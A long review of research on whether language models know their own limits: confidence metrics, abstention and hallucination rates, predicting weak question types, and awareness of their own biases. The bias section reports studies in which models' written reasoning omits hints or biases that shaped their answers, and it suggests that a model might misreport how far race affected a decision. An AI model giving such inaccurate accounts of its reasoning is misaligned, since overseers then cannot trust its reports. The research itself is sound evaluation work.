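Meta-d′ was designed for tasks with two possible answers, and *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* treats it as unusable for anything else. But Servajean and Servajean say that researchers can apply it to open questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two categories, though the assumptions behind it may then fail. Recent work in psychology also disputes the claim that the M-ratio is fully independent of accuracy and of a general tendency to give high or low ratings. The M-ratio can also exceed 1 if the model gets more information between answering and rating,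 for example by reasoning further.

The M-ratio is also of limited use to most users, because it measures how well a model uses its evidence. A model with very little evidence can score a perfect 1 even though its confidence is nearly useless for spotting errors. The AUROC is better for deciding which answers to double-check, while the M-ratio is better for comparing two models' self-knowledge. Where the M-ratio doesn't apply, researchers can match the models for accuracy instead, as they can when comparing models with people.

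### Rating the difficulty of a question

A test that did not ask for confidence gave much worse results. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models answer questions and rate their difficulty. The questions came from a medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the SAT, a US college admission test. One might expect a model that knows its limits to rate the questions it gets wrong as harder. The ratings predicted wrong answers barely better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.56. GPT-5 did best with 0.67, and Llama 2 scored exactly 0.50.

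Li and colleagues conclude that the models can't predict their own errors and lack the internal signal to do so. This conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because the researchers asked the models to judge how hard each question was for students, and showed them the correct answer while they did so. Rating a question as hard for students isn't the same as expecting to get it wrong yourself. A maths teacher, for example, may rate long division as hard for ten-year-olds and still expect to do it correctly.

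In the study, 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students were answered correctly by more than nine in ten of the models. A model could therefore rate difficulty for students perfectly and still predict its own mistakes badly. The models' ratings also clustered at the easy end of the scale, so they provide little basis for separating right answers from wrong ones.

GPT-5's figures are also imprecise. It got about 98% of the 1,338 SAT reading and writing questions right, so its AUROC of 0.72 on them is based on roughly 30 mistakes.

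The study shows that models make little use of their own chance of failing when they judge how hard a question is, but it is weak evidence about whether they know that chance. GPT-5 was tested in both this study and the M-ratio experiments. It seemed almost unable to recognize its errors in this study, but fairly good at recognizing them in the M-ratio experiments. The tasks differed, so we can't attribute the contrast entirely to the wording. Asking GPT-5 for its confidence on the same exam questions would have been a far more direct test.

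### Declining to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) directly tests whether a model invents facts, which judging sentences doesn't require it to do. The model can answer or decline difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often the model guessed when it didn't have the answer. This is calculated as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only in part.

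Current models differ widely on this rate. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 appears to guess far more often. It got 68% of the questions right, the highest share of any model listed, and had a net score of 46. That means it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly, which is 69% of those it did not get right.

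The hallucination rate depends on how willing a model is to answer when it is unsure, as well as on its self-knowledge, so Gemini's large lead in these figures doesn't by itself show that it knows itself better. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is given 100 questions and is 90% sure of its answer to 50 of them, 50% sure on 30 and 10% sure on 20. If it answers everything, it gets 62 right and 38 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%. If it declines the 20 questions it is least sure about, it gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and the rate is 50%. If it answers only when it is 90% sure, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and the rate is 9%.

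The imaginary model has the same knowledge of itself in all three cases. Its net score is 40 whether its rate is 50% or 9%, because caution loses it as many right answers as it avoids wrong ones. Real models may also be giving up right answers to avoid wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% of the questions right, well below Claude Fable 5.1. Some of that gap may be due to gaps in Gemini's knowledge, and some to right answers it chose not to give.

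A low rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, however little it knew. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models tested, 53%, but guessed on 88% of the questions it didn't get right, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Changes in the rate are more informative when considered with changes in accuracy. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% in September 2026, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra's accuracy was four points higher. A model that had only become more cautious would have lost some right answers. But Astra may also know more facts, which could hide such a loss, so this is only mild evidence that it is better at recognising what it doesn't know.

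A researcher could separate caution from self-knowledge by making the model answer the questions it declined. A model with no self-knowledge would do as well on those questions as on the ones it answered. The imaginary model, at its most cautious, declined 50 questions and would have got 17 of them right. The researcher could also ask the model how confident it is in each answer and compute the AUROC. For the imaginary model this is 0.85 however cautious it is, because changing the threshold for declining doesn't change the order of its confidences.

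## Finding the question types a model gets wrong

A model's confidence in individual answers can help a user decide which ones to check, but it doesn't show what the doubtful answers have in common. A law firm deciding where to use a model would learn more from being told that the model is weak on tax law than from seeing a low confidence score on one answer.

To find out whether a model knows its weak spots, a researcher chooses a set of question types and measures the model's accuracy on each. In a separate conversation, before the model has attempted any of the questions, the researcher describes the types and asks what share of each the model would get right. The smaller the average gap between predicted and measured accuracy, the better the model's predictions.

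That gap means little without a baseline. A model whose accuracy hardly varies across question types will be nearly right if it predicts its overall average for every type, so a useful prediction has to beat that. It also has to be more accurate than using other models' average score on each type as the prediction, because a model that predicts a low score on abstract algebra may only have learned that AI models generally do badly on it. The researcher can also ask a different model to predict the same scores from the same information. If that model predicts them equally well, the first model's predictions about itself add nothing.

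### Calibrated overall, wrong about every type

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 92% of the 700 type A questions right and 52% of the 300 type B questions, which makes 800 right answers, or 80%. If it gives 80% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, even though its confidence is 12 points too low on type A and 28 points too high on type B. The errors cancel because 700 × 12 equals 300 × 28. The model could instead state its true accuracy for each type, giving 92% confidence on type A and 52% on type B.

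| | Always says 80% | States each type's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on type A (92% right) | 80% | 92% |
| Confidence on type B (52% right) | 80% | 52% |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.126 |
| Type-2 AUROC on all questions | 0.5 | 0.76 |
| Type-2 AUROC within each type | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The AUROC of 0.76 comes entirely from the difference between the types. Within each type, every answer gets the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pairing each of the 800 right answers with each of the 200 wrong ones makes 160,000 pairs. In 92,736 of them, the right answer is of type A and the wrong one is of type B, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 8,736 pairs the types are reversed, so the wrong answer has the higher confidence. The remaining 58,528 pairs are ties because both answers are of the same type.

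An AUROC computed across all question types can't show whether a model's confidence reflects whether each answer is correct or only how hard each question type is for the model. Researchers can tell which by also computing the AUROC within each type.

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the name multicalibration for a strict form of calibration within groups. It requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, at every level of confidence. The groups can overlap, so one question might belong to the groups for tax law, arithmetic and long questions.

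A developer looks for a group and a confidence level where the model's confidence is too high or too low on average, shifts it by the size of the gap, and repeats until no such gap remains. Each shift lowers the Brier score, so the process has to end. The example takes two shifts, of 12 and 28 points, which lower the Brier score by the average squared shift: 0.7 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.28² = 0.034.

Multicalibration only covers the groups on the list. If nobody has thought of type B, the model that always says 80% passes.

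### Choosing the types

Questions are easiest to group by subject because many tests already label them that way. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, covers 57 subjects, including abstract algebra and international law. But questions on one subject, such as medicine, can require skills as different as recalling a fact and doing a calculation.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives a reason to group questions by skill instead of subject. It compared how well several kinds of self-assessment, including confidence and expected or felt effort, predict a model's success. Effort was most often the best predictor, and the subject of a task did not indicate which kind would work. The study then regrouped the tasks by the thinking they require.

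Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for types of error that people could describe. They used parts of MMLU and MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems labelled by skill, with 49 skills in all. They flagged a subject or skill if the model got at least a third of its questions wrong. They also calculated coverage, the share of all the model's errors that fall within the flagged subjects and skills.

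On MathCAMPS, GPT-3.5 had five flagged skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Among MMLU's health subjects, two accounted for 37% of GPT-3.5's errors. All the maths subjects were flagged, so a user following the flags would not use GPT-3.5 for maths.

Describable error types do exist, at least in these older models, but most of the errors fell outside them. GPT-4o made 89% of its MathCAMPS mistakes on skills it usually got right, so knowing its one weak skill would not have been enough to predict those mistakes. Stronger models will probably have fewer question types that they fail a third of the time, so researchers may need to use a lower threshold.

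When no labels exist, a researcher can look for patterns in the model's past errors. Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic methods to see whether they could recover the flagged types. The simplest gave GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common. Others grouped the questions by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and then had a model describe each group. A separate model rated how well the descriptions matched the flagged types, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

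The plain method scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on which model's errors it described. A more elaborate method from earlier work, which grouped questions by embedding, never scored above 3.3. A score of 4 usually meant a usable description, while a 3 often left out something important. On GPT-4o's own errors, which had only one type to find, GPT-4o scored 3.

These scores somewhat overstate how well a method works, because they count the known types it finds but ignore any it describes that aren't there. Chance alone can easily produce false types. If a researcher sorts 1,000 questions into 50 arbitrary groups of 20, and the model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its accuracy on the worst group will typically be about 60%. Anyone who finds a type by searching through errors should therefore measure the model's accuracy again on new questions of that type.

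Knowing that a question type is difficult helps only if you can tell which questions belong to it. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 became better at predicting its failures. On questions about global facts, their accuracy rose from 13% to 87%. But on moral scenarios it fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit them. A model with a correct list of the question types it gets wrong could make the same mistake.

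### Predictions against baselines

In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to estimate their own accuracy in 20 MMLU subjects. GPT-5.5's estimates were off by 14 percentage points on average, and GLM-5's by 10. Fourteen of the 18 models did better than a flat guess of 50% for every subject, but that guess is very easy to beat because most of the models get more than 80% of the questions right.

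Yin and colleagues split the error into two parts. The first is overall bias, which is how much too high or too low the model rates itself across all subjects. The second is the error in the differences between subjects that remains after subtracting that bias. The overall bias varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, rated itself 25 points too high, while Claude Opus 4.7 rated itself 23 points too low. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated itself 68 points too low, a gap so large that it may have misunderstood the task.

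The study is less informative about differences between subjects. Its main results compare the estimates with accuracy in sessions of 50 questions spread over 20 subjects, which leaves two or three questions per subject. With three questions per subject, a model that gets 93% right in every subject would still have measured scores that differ from its average by about 11 points by chance. GPT-5.5 got 93% of its answers right, and its error in estimating the differences between subjects was also about 11 points, so these figures can't show whether it knew anything about its stronger and weaker subjects.

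In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a comparison closer to the one described at the start of this section. One of their nine tests measured accuracy by subject, and they correlated it with several kinds of prediction. These correlations don't show whether the predictions were too high or too low overall.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with measured accuracy |
|---|---|
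| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.06 |
| The model, about itself, after reading the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The model, about capable AI in general, after reading the exact questions | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, after reading the exact questions | 0.62 |
| A different model that knows the model's name and past results | 0.19 |
| Other models' measured accuracy, averaged | 0.83 |

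The models' own predictions from a description were close to useless, partly, perhaps, because a description leaves out how hard the questions are. "College physics" could mean recalling a definition or working through a page of algebra, and the researcher's questions may not be the ones the model has in mind. Reading the questions improved the models' own predictions considerably, but predictions about AI in general improved almost as much. The 0.62 for other models' predictions is slightly inflated because averaging several predictions removes some of the noise in each.

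Other models' measured accuracy predicted a model's accuracy on each subject far better than any model's stated predictions did. This is partly because models do badly on the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to one model. That left very little that only self-knowledge could predict, so the test is poor evidence that models lack private knowledge of their weak subjects. But models working from a description also didn't predict the 96% that they share with other models, which they could in principle have learned from published test results.

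To test self-knowledge, a researcher should pick question types on which models differ in accuracy. The model could then predict where it will do better or worse than other models, rather than which subjects are hard in general.

### How stable a map is

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of single-answer confidence by subject. It covers 33 models from eight families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. In March and April 2026, each model answered up to 1,500 MMLU questions, 250 from each of six subject groups, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Cacioli computed each model's AUROC in each subject group.

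AUROC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, not how many mistakes it makes. The average AUROC was highest, at 0.75, for applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting. Models also made the most mistakes in those subjects, with an average accuracy of 83%. In the humanities they were right 92% of the time, but the AUROC was only 0.69. A user might reasonably expect these models to make more errors on legal questions than on humanities questions, but also expect their confidence to be more helpful in finding those errors.

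Factual recall came second with 0.70, followed by social and moral subjects with almost the same figure. Natural science and formal reasoning, which includes maths and logic, came last with 0.66 each. Cacioli checked this order by drawing new samples from the questions 500 times. Applied subjects came first every time, and natural science and formal reasoning were each in the bottom two more than 90% of the time. After correction for the number of comparisons, applied subjects were reliably ahead of every group except factual recall, and no other difference was reliable.

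Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, which the model either has or lacks, while a calculation can go wrong after a series of plausible steps. This is only a guess, because the study didn't examine the models' internal states. The groups, such as "formal reasoning", are also rather arbitrary. A model's AUROC in one subject predicted its AUROC in other subjects in the same group no better than in subjects in different groups.

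#### Split-half reliability

The order of the groups comes from averaging over 33 models, and the map for a single model was mostly noise. Cacioli showed this with split-half reliability, a standard check in psychological testing. The researcher randomly splits the questions in each group into two halves, makes a map of the model from each half, and correlates the two maps. If they don't agree, the map mainly reflects which questions happened to be in the test, rather than the model itself.

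The median correlation between the two halves of a model's map was 0.16. Each model's AUROC over all subjects was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.87 across models. Similarly, a quiz given to a class of 33 pupils can show that fractions are harder than decimals, even when it is too short to show which topic any one pupil finds hardest.

A shorter test is noisier, so the correlation between two halves of a test understates the reliability of the whole. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If a test has reliability *r*, one with *k* times as many questions has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For the Atlas maps, the correlation between halves is 0.16, which gives an estimated reliability of 0.27 for the full maps.

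The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many questions a stable map would need. Raising the reliability from 0.27 to 0.8, a common target, would require a test about 11 times as long, with roughly 2,700 questions per group. Only three of the six groups have that many questions in MMLU. The estimate is rough because the correlation is uncertain. Another way of averaging the correlation in the same study gave 0.08, which would raise the requirement to about 6,000 questions per group.

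To have a four in five chance of detecting the difference between 85% accuracy on one question type and 75% on another, a researcher needs about 250 questions of each type, or about 1,000 if the difference is only five points. An AUROC map needs more questions because good models make few mistakes. The Atlas had a median of 20 errors per combination of model and subject group, and fewer than ten in 28 of the 198 combinations. Harder questions would produce more errors, but the map would then describe performance on hard questions.

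It is easy to read too much into one model's results by subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.89 in applied subjects and 0.49, or no better than chance, in science. Cacioli concludes that the difference isn't sampling noise because the uncertainty ranges of the two figures don't overlap. That seems too confident. The science figure rests on only seven errors, and resampling those seven can't show how different errors would have changed it. This was also the widest gap among 33 models, and chance usually makes the widest of many noisy gaps look large.

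Running the same questions again does not replace splitting them. Cacioli repeated the test on GLM-5 three months later, and the six groups ranked in a similar order on the 598 shared questions (correlation 0.77). But the model got nearly all the same questions right and wrong as before, so the repeat shows that GLM-5 behaves consistently on those questions and gives little evidence of how it would do on others.

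#### A false finding from a parser

A software fault produced one of the most striking results in the first version of the Atlas. The program that extracted the confidence from each reply filled in 50 whenever it couldn't find a number, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 answers from GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model. So the model appeared to have wildly variable confidence and an AUROC of only 0.53, which Cacioli presented as a distinct way for a model to fail. On the 518 usable answers that had a real confidence, the AUROC was 0.80.

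The fault produced a score near chance because it replaced about 65% of the confidences with 50, leaving only about 12% of the pairs of right and wrong answers with two real values. The other pairs were either ties or about equally likely to favour either answer, so an AUROC of 0.80 on that 12% raises the overall AUROC from 0.50 to just 0.54.

Cacioli found the error by re-analysing the raw replies and withdrew the claim and a conclusion about OpenAI's training methods that relied on it. The 518 answers are not a random sample, because the model left out its confidence more often in some subjects than in others. Before interpreting an odd result for one model, a researcher should count how many of its values the software filled in and read a few dozen replies.

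#### When the model or the wording changes

A map of the question types a model gets wrong also needs to be redone when a new model replaces the old one. Between Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the overall AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.77. Of 321 questions that Cacioli found the older model had got wrong with at least 70% confidence, the newer one answered 83% correctly, but its confidence in the rest was only about three points lower. Most of the improvement came from making fewer confident mistakes rather than from being less confident in wrong answers.

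Claude Opus 4.5 improved in a different way. It corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident mistakes, but its confidence in the rest fell by eight points. The rise in both AUROCs doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone who relies on the model's confidence.

The way a researcher asks for confidence affects the map too. Twenty of the models had also taken another test, in which they chose after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Their AUROCs on that test did not correlate with those in the Atlas. The two tests also used different questions, so the way of asking for confidence may not be the only cause, but a map from one test doesn't apply to another.

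### What models say about their own abilities

A researcher can also ask a model to write a question it would get wrong. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question they would probably fail, give the correct answer and explain why they would fail. Nearly all of them wrote factual questions they could answer. A small Llama model asked for the capital of France and explained that it might pick Berlin. Claude 3.7 Sonnet asked for the exact value of the gravitational constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked which fruit is not a true berry.

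The task is awkward because a model that can supply the right answer can usually give it again. There are ways around this, such as shuffling a list and asking for its original order, but none of the models' responses used one or called the task impossible. The result may therefore reflect a lack of ingenuity as much as of self-knowledge. Ezra and colleagues also give examples rather than counts. A fairer test would have the model name a type of question it gets wrong and have someone else write the questions.

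The models did better when they only had to rank questions. Ezra and colleagues gave each of 15 models four MMLU questions with their answers and asked it to rank them by how hard it would find them. Larger models put about 70% of pairs in the right order and smaller ones about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that reason in writing before answering did no better than the others.

Even the 70% score doesn't clearly show that a model knows which questions it gets wrong. The study counted a question the model got wrong as harder than one it got right. If the model got both right, the question with the longer answer counted as harder. When a model gets 85% of the questions right, it gets both right in about 72% of pairs, so most of the score depends on predicting which answer will be longer.

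These models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also seem to misjudge their abilities. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) had recent models estimate their own scores on the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2 and the smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, and recent models generally underestimated their scores.

A large model and a small one put themselves at about the same point on the scale. Not knowing the scale well could explain why a model gets its score wrong, but not why the two scores were so similar. Without a system prompt, the instructions that normally tell a chatbot which model it is, the models also didn't know their version or whether they were a large or small member of their family. They usually knew only the family, such as Claude or ChatGPT.

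Variengien then let the models use the web and run code to test their own capabilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model worked out how recent its training data was and concluded that it must have been released after that date. This is a sensible inference about the model's age, but it doesn't show how well the model performs. Variengien describes these as quick experimental results, so the details may change with more careful testing.

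Variengien suspects that models get their picture of themselves mostly from descriptions of earlier models in their training data, and much less from their own behaviour. The LADDER results fit this idea. Older and smaller models such as Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B rated themselves 20 to 25 points too high, while several of the newest rated themselves 15 or more points too low, as one would expect if each had guessed the level of a typical AI model. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fit less well, since their estimates were within six points of their true level.

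A model that misjudges which question types it gets wrong may still be able to use accurate information about them. When Yin and colleagues gave each model its measured accuracy by subject, all 18 models reported the figures back exactly. A developer who has measured which types a model gets wrong can list them in the system prompt next to the model's name.

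## Mapping a model's own biases

A bias may not show up in a model's accuracy on any type of question. Suppose a model favours whichever option comes first in a multiple-choice question. This raises its score when the first option is right and lowers it when another option is right, so the effects partly cancel out on a test with shuffled options. Its scores in law and medicine then look unremarkable, although the order of the options decided some of its answers. To find a bias like this, a researcher has to change the irrelevant feature, in this case the order of the options, and see whether the answers change.

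### Matched questions

To measure a bias, a researcher writes two versions of each question that differ only in one feature, which shouldn't affect the answer, and gives each version to the model in a new conversation. The bias is the average difference between the two sets of answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. In one test, a marketing manager has to choose how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service. One version asks only for the percentage, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to spend more than 87%. If the model picks higher percentages in the second version, the 87% is pulling its answers up.

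It isn't always obvious which features are irrelevant. Software generated the 87, but the model isn't told that and could reasonably treat the number as a hint about what managers usually spend. The order of two answers is a safer feature to test, because there is no good reason to prefer an answer for coming first.

In another conversation, the researcher describes the two versions and asks the model to predict the direction and size of the difference in its own answers, in another model's and in people's. Asking for a checkable number, such as how often the model will pick the first answer, is better than asking whether the model is biased. The other model and a group of people then take the same test, but each person should see only one version, because someone who saw both would remember the first.

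One bias gives only one prediction about the model, which could be right by luck, so a useful map needs to cover a dozen or more features. As with question types, the predictions also have to beat simple baselines, such as predicting no bias or predicting the average bias of other models.

Researchers should measure behaviour by counting the model's choices, not by having another AI model rate them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that AI judges' ratings of a model tended to agree with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not. A model that describes itself inaccurately could therefore seem self-aware because the AI judge makes the same mistake.

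### An example with 800 judgements

Suppose a company uses a model to choose the better of two draft replies to a customer. A researcher has the model judge each of 400 pairs of replies twice, once in each order. If order made no difference, the model would choose the same reply both times, and the first-shown reply would win exactly 400 of the 800 judgements. This is true even if one reply in each pair is much better, because each reply is shown first once.

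In fact, the first-shown reply wins 496 times, or 62%, so the model has a lean of 12 points towards it. Here is one way the 400 pairs could produce that figure:

| What the model chose | Pairs | Wins for the first-shown reply |
|---|---|---|
| The same reply in both orders | 276 | 276 |
| Whichever reply came first | 110 | 220 |
| Whichever reply came second | 14 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 496 |

The verdict changed with the order in 124 pairs (31%), so the problem is bigger than it might seem from the "12 points". Some of those changes could be random, but random changes would favour the second reply about as often as the first. The margin of error on the 62% is about 2.5 points either way.

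Asked beforehand, the model predicts that the first-shown reply will win 52% of its own judgements and 60% of another model's. The first-shown reply actually wins 62% of its own judgements, so the model has the direction of its bias right but underestimates the size by 10 points. A model that denied having any bias would be off by 12 points, so this model knows very little about this bias.

### A blind spot or a real difference

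The model also predicts that the other model will lean 8 points further than it will itself. This looks like the human bias blind spot, people's tendency to see bias in others more readily than in themselves. But the other model might really be more biased, so the researcher has to measure both models and subtract the real gap between them from the predicted gap.

| Other model's measured rate | Error about itself | Error about the other model | Blind spot |
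|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 points too low | None | 10 points |
| 64% | 10 points too low | 4 points too low | 6 points |
| 70% | 10 points too low | 10 points too low | None |

If the other model's rate is 60%, the first model predicted that rate correctly but missed most of its own bias. If the rate is 70%, the first model correctly predicted that the other's rate is 8 points higher than its own, but underestimated the effect of order equally in both. The error in that case reflects ignorance about position bias rather than favouritism towards itself.

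Models often differ in their biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers, one a padded version of the other. On a scale where zero means no preference about length and positive scores favour the longer answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. A self-report from Claude Sonnet 4 that it favoured long answers less than Llama did would therefore have been correct.

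Models even differ in whether they favour their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models as judges and found that eight favoured their own work, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias either way. So a model's denial that it favours its own work may be accurate, and a researcher can't reject it just because AI judges have a reputation for self-preference.

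### How common the biases are

Malberg and colleagues ran 30,000 tests of 30 cognitive biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of them. Those models are now several generations old, but the study helped establish that models have many of the biases psychologists have found in people.

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) tested 45 models on eight biases and collected about 2.8 million responses for *The Bias is in the Details*. The models gave biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models generally gave fewer biased answers. More detailed prompts also reduced most biases, but made models more likely to blame a person's behaviour on character instead of circumstances.

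These percentages are hard to interpret because they count biased answers instead of measuring how far an irrelevant feature shifted the model's answers. The definition of a biased answer is also debatable. In one of the study's examples, one person wears overalls and another dress trousers, and the model has to say which is the therapist and which is the electrician. Saying the therapist is the one in dress trousers counts as biased, but clothes are evidence of someone's job.

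The study is more useful for showing how much one model's results can vary from one bias to another. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, gave biased answers in about 1% of the tests of confirmation bias and 74% of the tests of framing, where the wording of a choice affects the decision. An overall bias score would hide this difference, and so would asking the model whether it is biased in general.

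*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used matched questions to test GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. When the models compared two texts, the order changed their choice in 30%, 56% and 66% of cases respectively. On multiple-choice opinion questions, all three chose the first option 77–79% of the time, against about 37% by chance. Triggers such as anchors had smaller effects, shifting the models' numerical judgements by 3 to 8 points on average.

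Huang and colleagues also tried prompts designed to counteract the biases. The prompts raised a score for ignoring the position of answer options by 40.5%, and accuracy on questions that invite social stereotypes by 5.9%. They had almost no effect on comparisons of two texts, and they lowered accuracy on questions testing judgement by 4.4%. The researchers appear to have compared these prompts with ones that encouraged the bias, so the improvement over an ordinary prompt may be smaller.

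A warning would plausibly work best for position bias, because the order of the options carries no information and a model can ignore it completely. A model told that past examples are misleading has to estimate how much less to rely on them, and it may discount them too much. To correct a bias, a model therefore needs some idea of its size as well as the knowledge that it exists.

### Habits and preferences from training

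Researchers can test whether a model knows about a habit by training the habit into it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking risks, without ever describing it. According to *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), these models could then report their new tendency with significant accuracy, even with no example of it in the conversation.

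Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models could also report how strongly each factor influenced their choices. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five ways, including size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight from −100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

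The researchers had each model make 5,000 new choices and worked out its actual weights from those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the model to report its weights. The correlation between the reported and actual weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the original versions of the models, which hadn't learned these preferences, answered the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not just guessing what most people would want.

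The researchers then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models, similar training raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in people is about 0.80.

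The results for new characters are harder to interpret. GPT-4o probably assumes that a typical buyer wants a larger flat, both when choosing for a new character and when reporting that character's weights, and another model could make the same assumption. The next test is whether a different model can predict GPT-4o's weights as well as GPT-4o does. Reported weights can also correlate highly with the actual weights and still be too large or too small.

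These experiments come close to testing knowledge of a bias, because a bias is a weight on a feature that should have none. But a model has no obvious reason to misreport a preference for low ceilings. A model asked how much a job applicant's race affected its decision has learned which answer is acceptable, and may give that answer whatever weight it actually gave to race.

### Biases nobody trained in

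Researchers can look for a model's account of its biases in the reasoning it writes before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) found that this reasoning often left out a hint that had determined the answer.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for biases that models' written reasoning doesn't mention. Seven models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. An AI model read 30 applications for each task and suggested features that might affect the decision. For each feature, the researchers' software took up to 2,500 applications, produced versions of them with and without the feature, and compared the decisions. The researchers counted a bias as unmentioned if the model gave the feature as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

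Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it called the debt a serious problem in one and said that good credit outweighed it in the other. In hiring, several models favoured women and applicants with names common among Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 points.

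The search found biases that earlier work had missed, such as one towards applicants who spoke Spanish. However, a third of the effects are uncertain because their confidence intervals included zero. The study also does not show how often models fail to mention a bias, because it discarded the features that the models did mention.

A model may also know about a bias that it leaves out of its written reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues' results are evidence against relying on written reasoning to reveal biases. But they did not ask Claude how much religion would affect its decisions, so the results are only weak evidence that it couldn't have reported its biases.

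A model that searches its own reasoning for prejudice might miss the most useful clue. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) studied about 125,000 pieces of reasoning by two Qwen models on questions that can lead a model to rely on a stereotype. The strongest predictor of a stereotyped answer was overthinking, such as going back over the same options more than three times, rather than openly prejudiced language. Stereotyped answers were rare, at 0.72% of the total.

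*Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT could recognise a bias in its own answer when asked to criticise it. But ChatGPT was trained on text about cognitive biases and may be able to name one in almost any answer. To rule this out, a researcher would have to ask the same question about answers with no such bias and count the false alarms.

#### Guessing what it would have decided

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked models to estimate what they would have decided without a piece of biasing information. They used 65 decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a promotion, and varied the person's gender and race to make 520 questions. The correct estimate was the decision the model made when gender and race were removed from the question.

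The researchers measured each answer by the log-odds of "yes" over "no", where zero means the two are equally likely. Including gender and race in the prompt moved GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 on average. When they asked it to answer as if it hadn't been given this information, its answers were 9.24 away from the ones it gave when the information was actually left out. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap grew from 1.34 to 5.46. Both models would have come closer by repeating their original answers.

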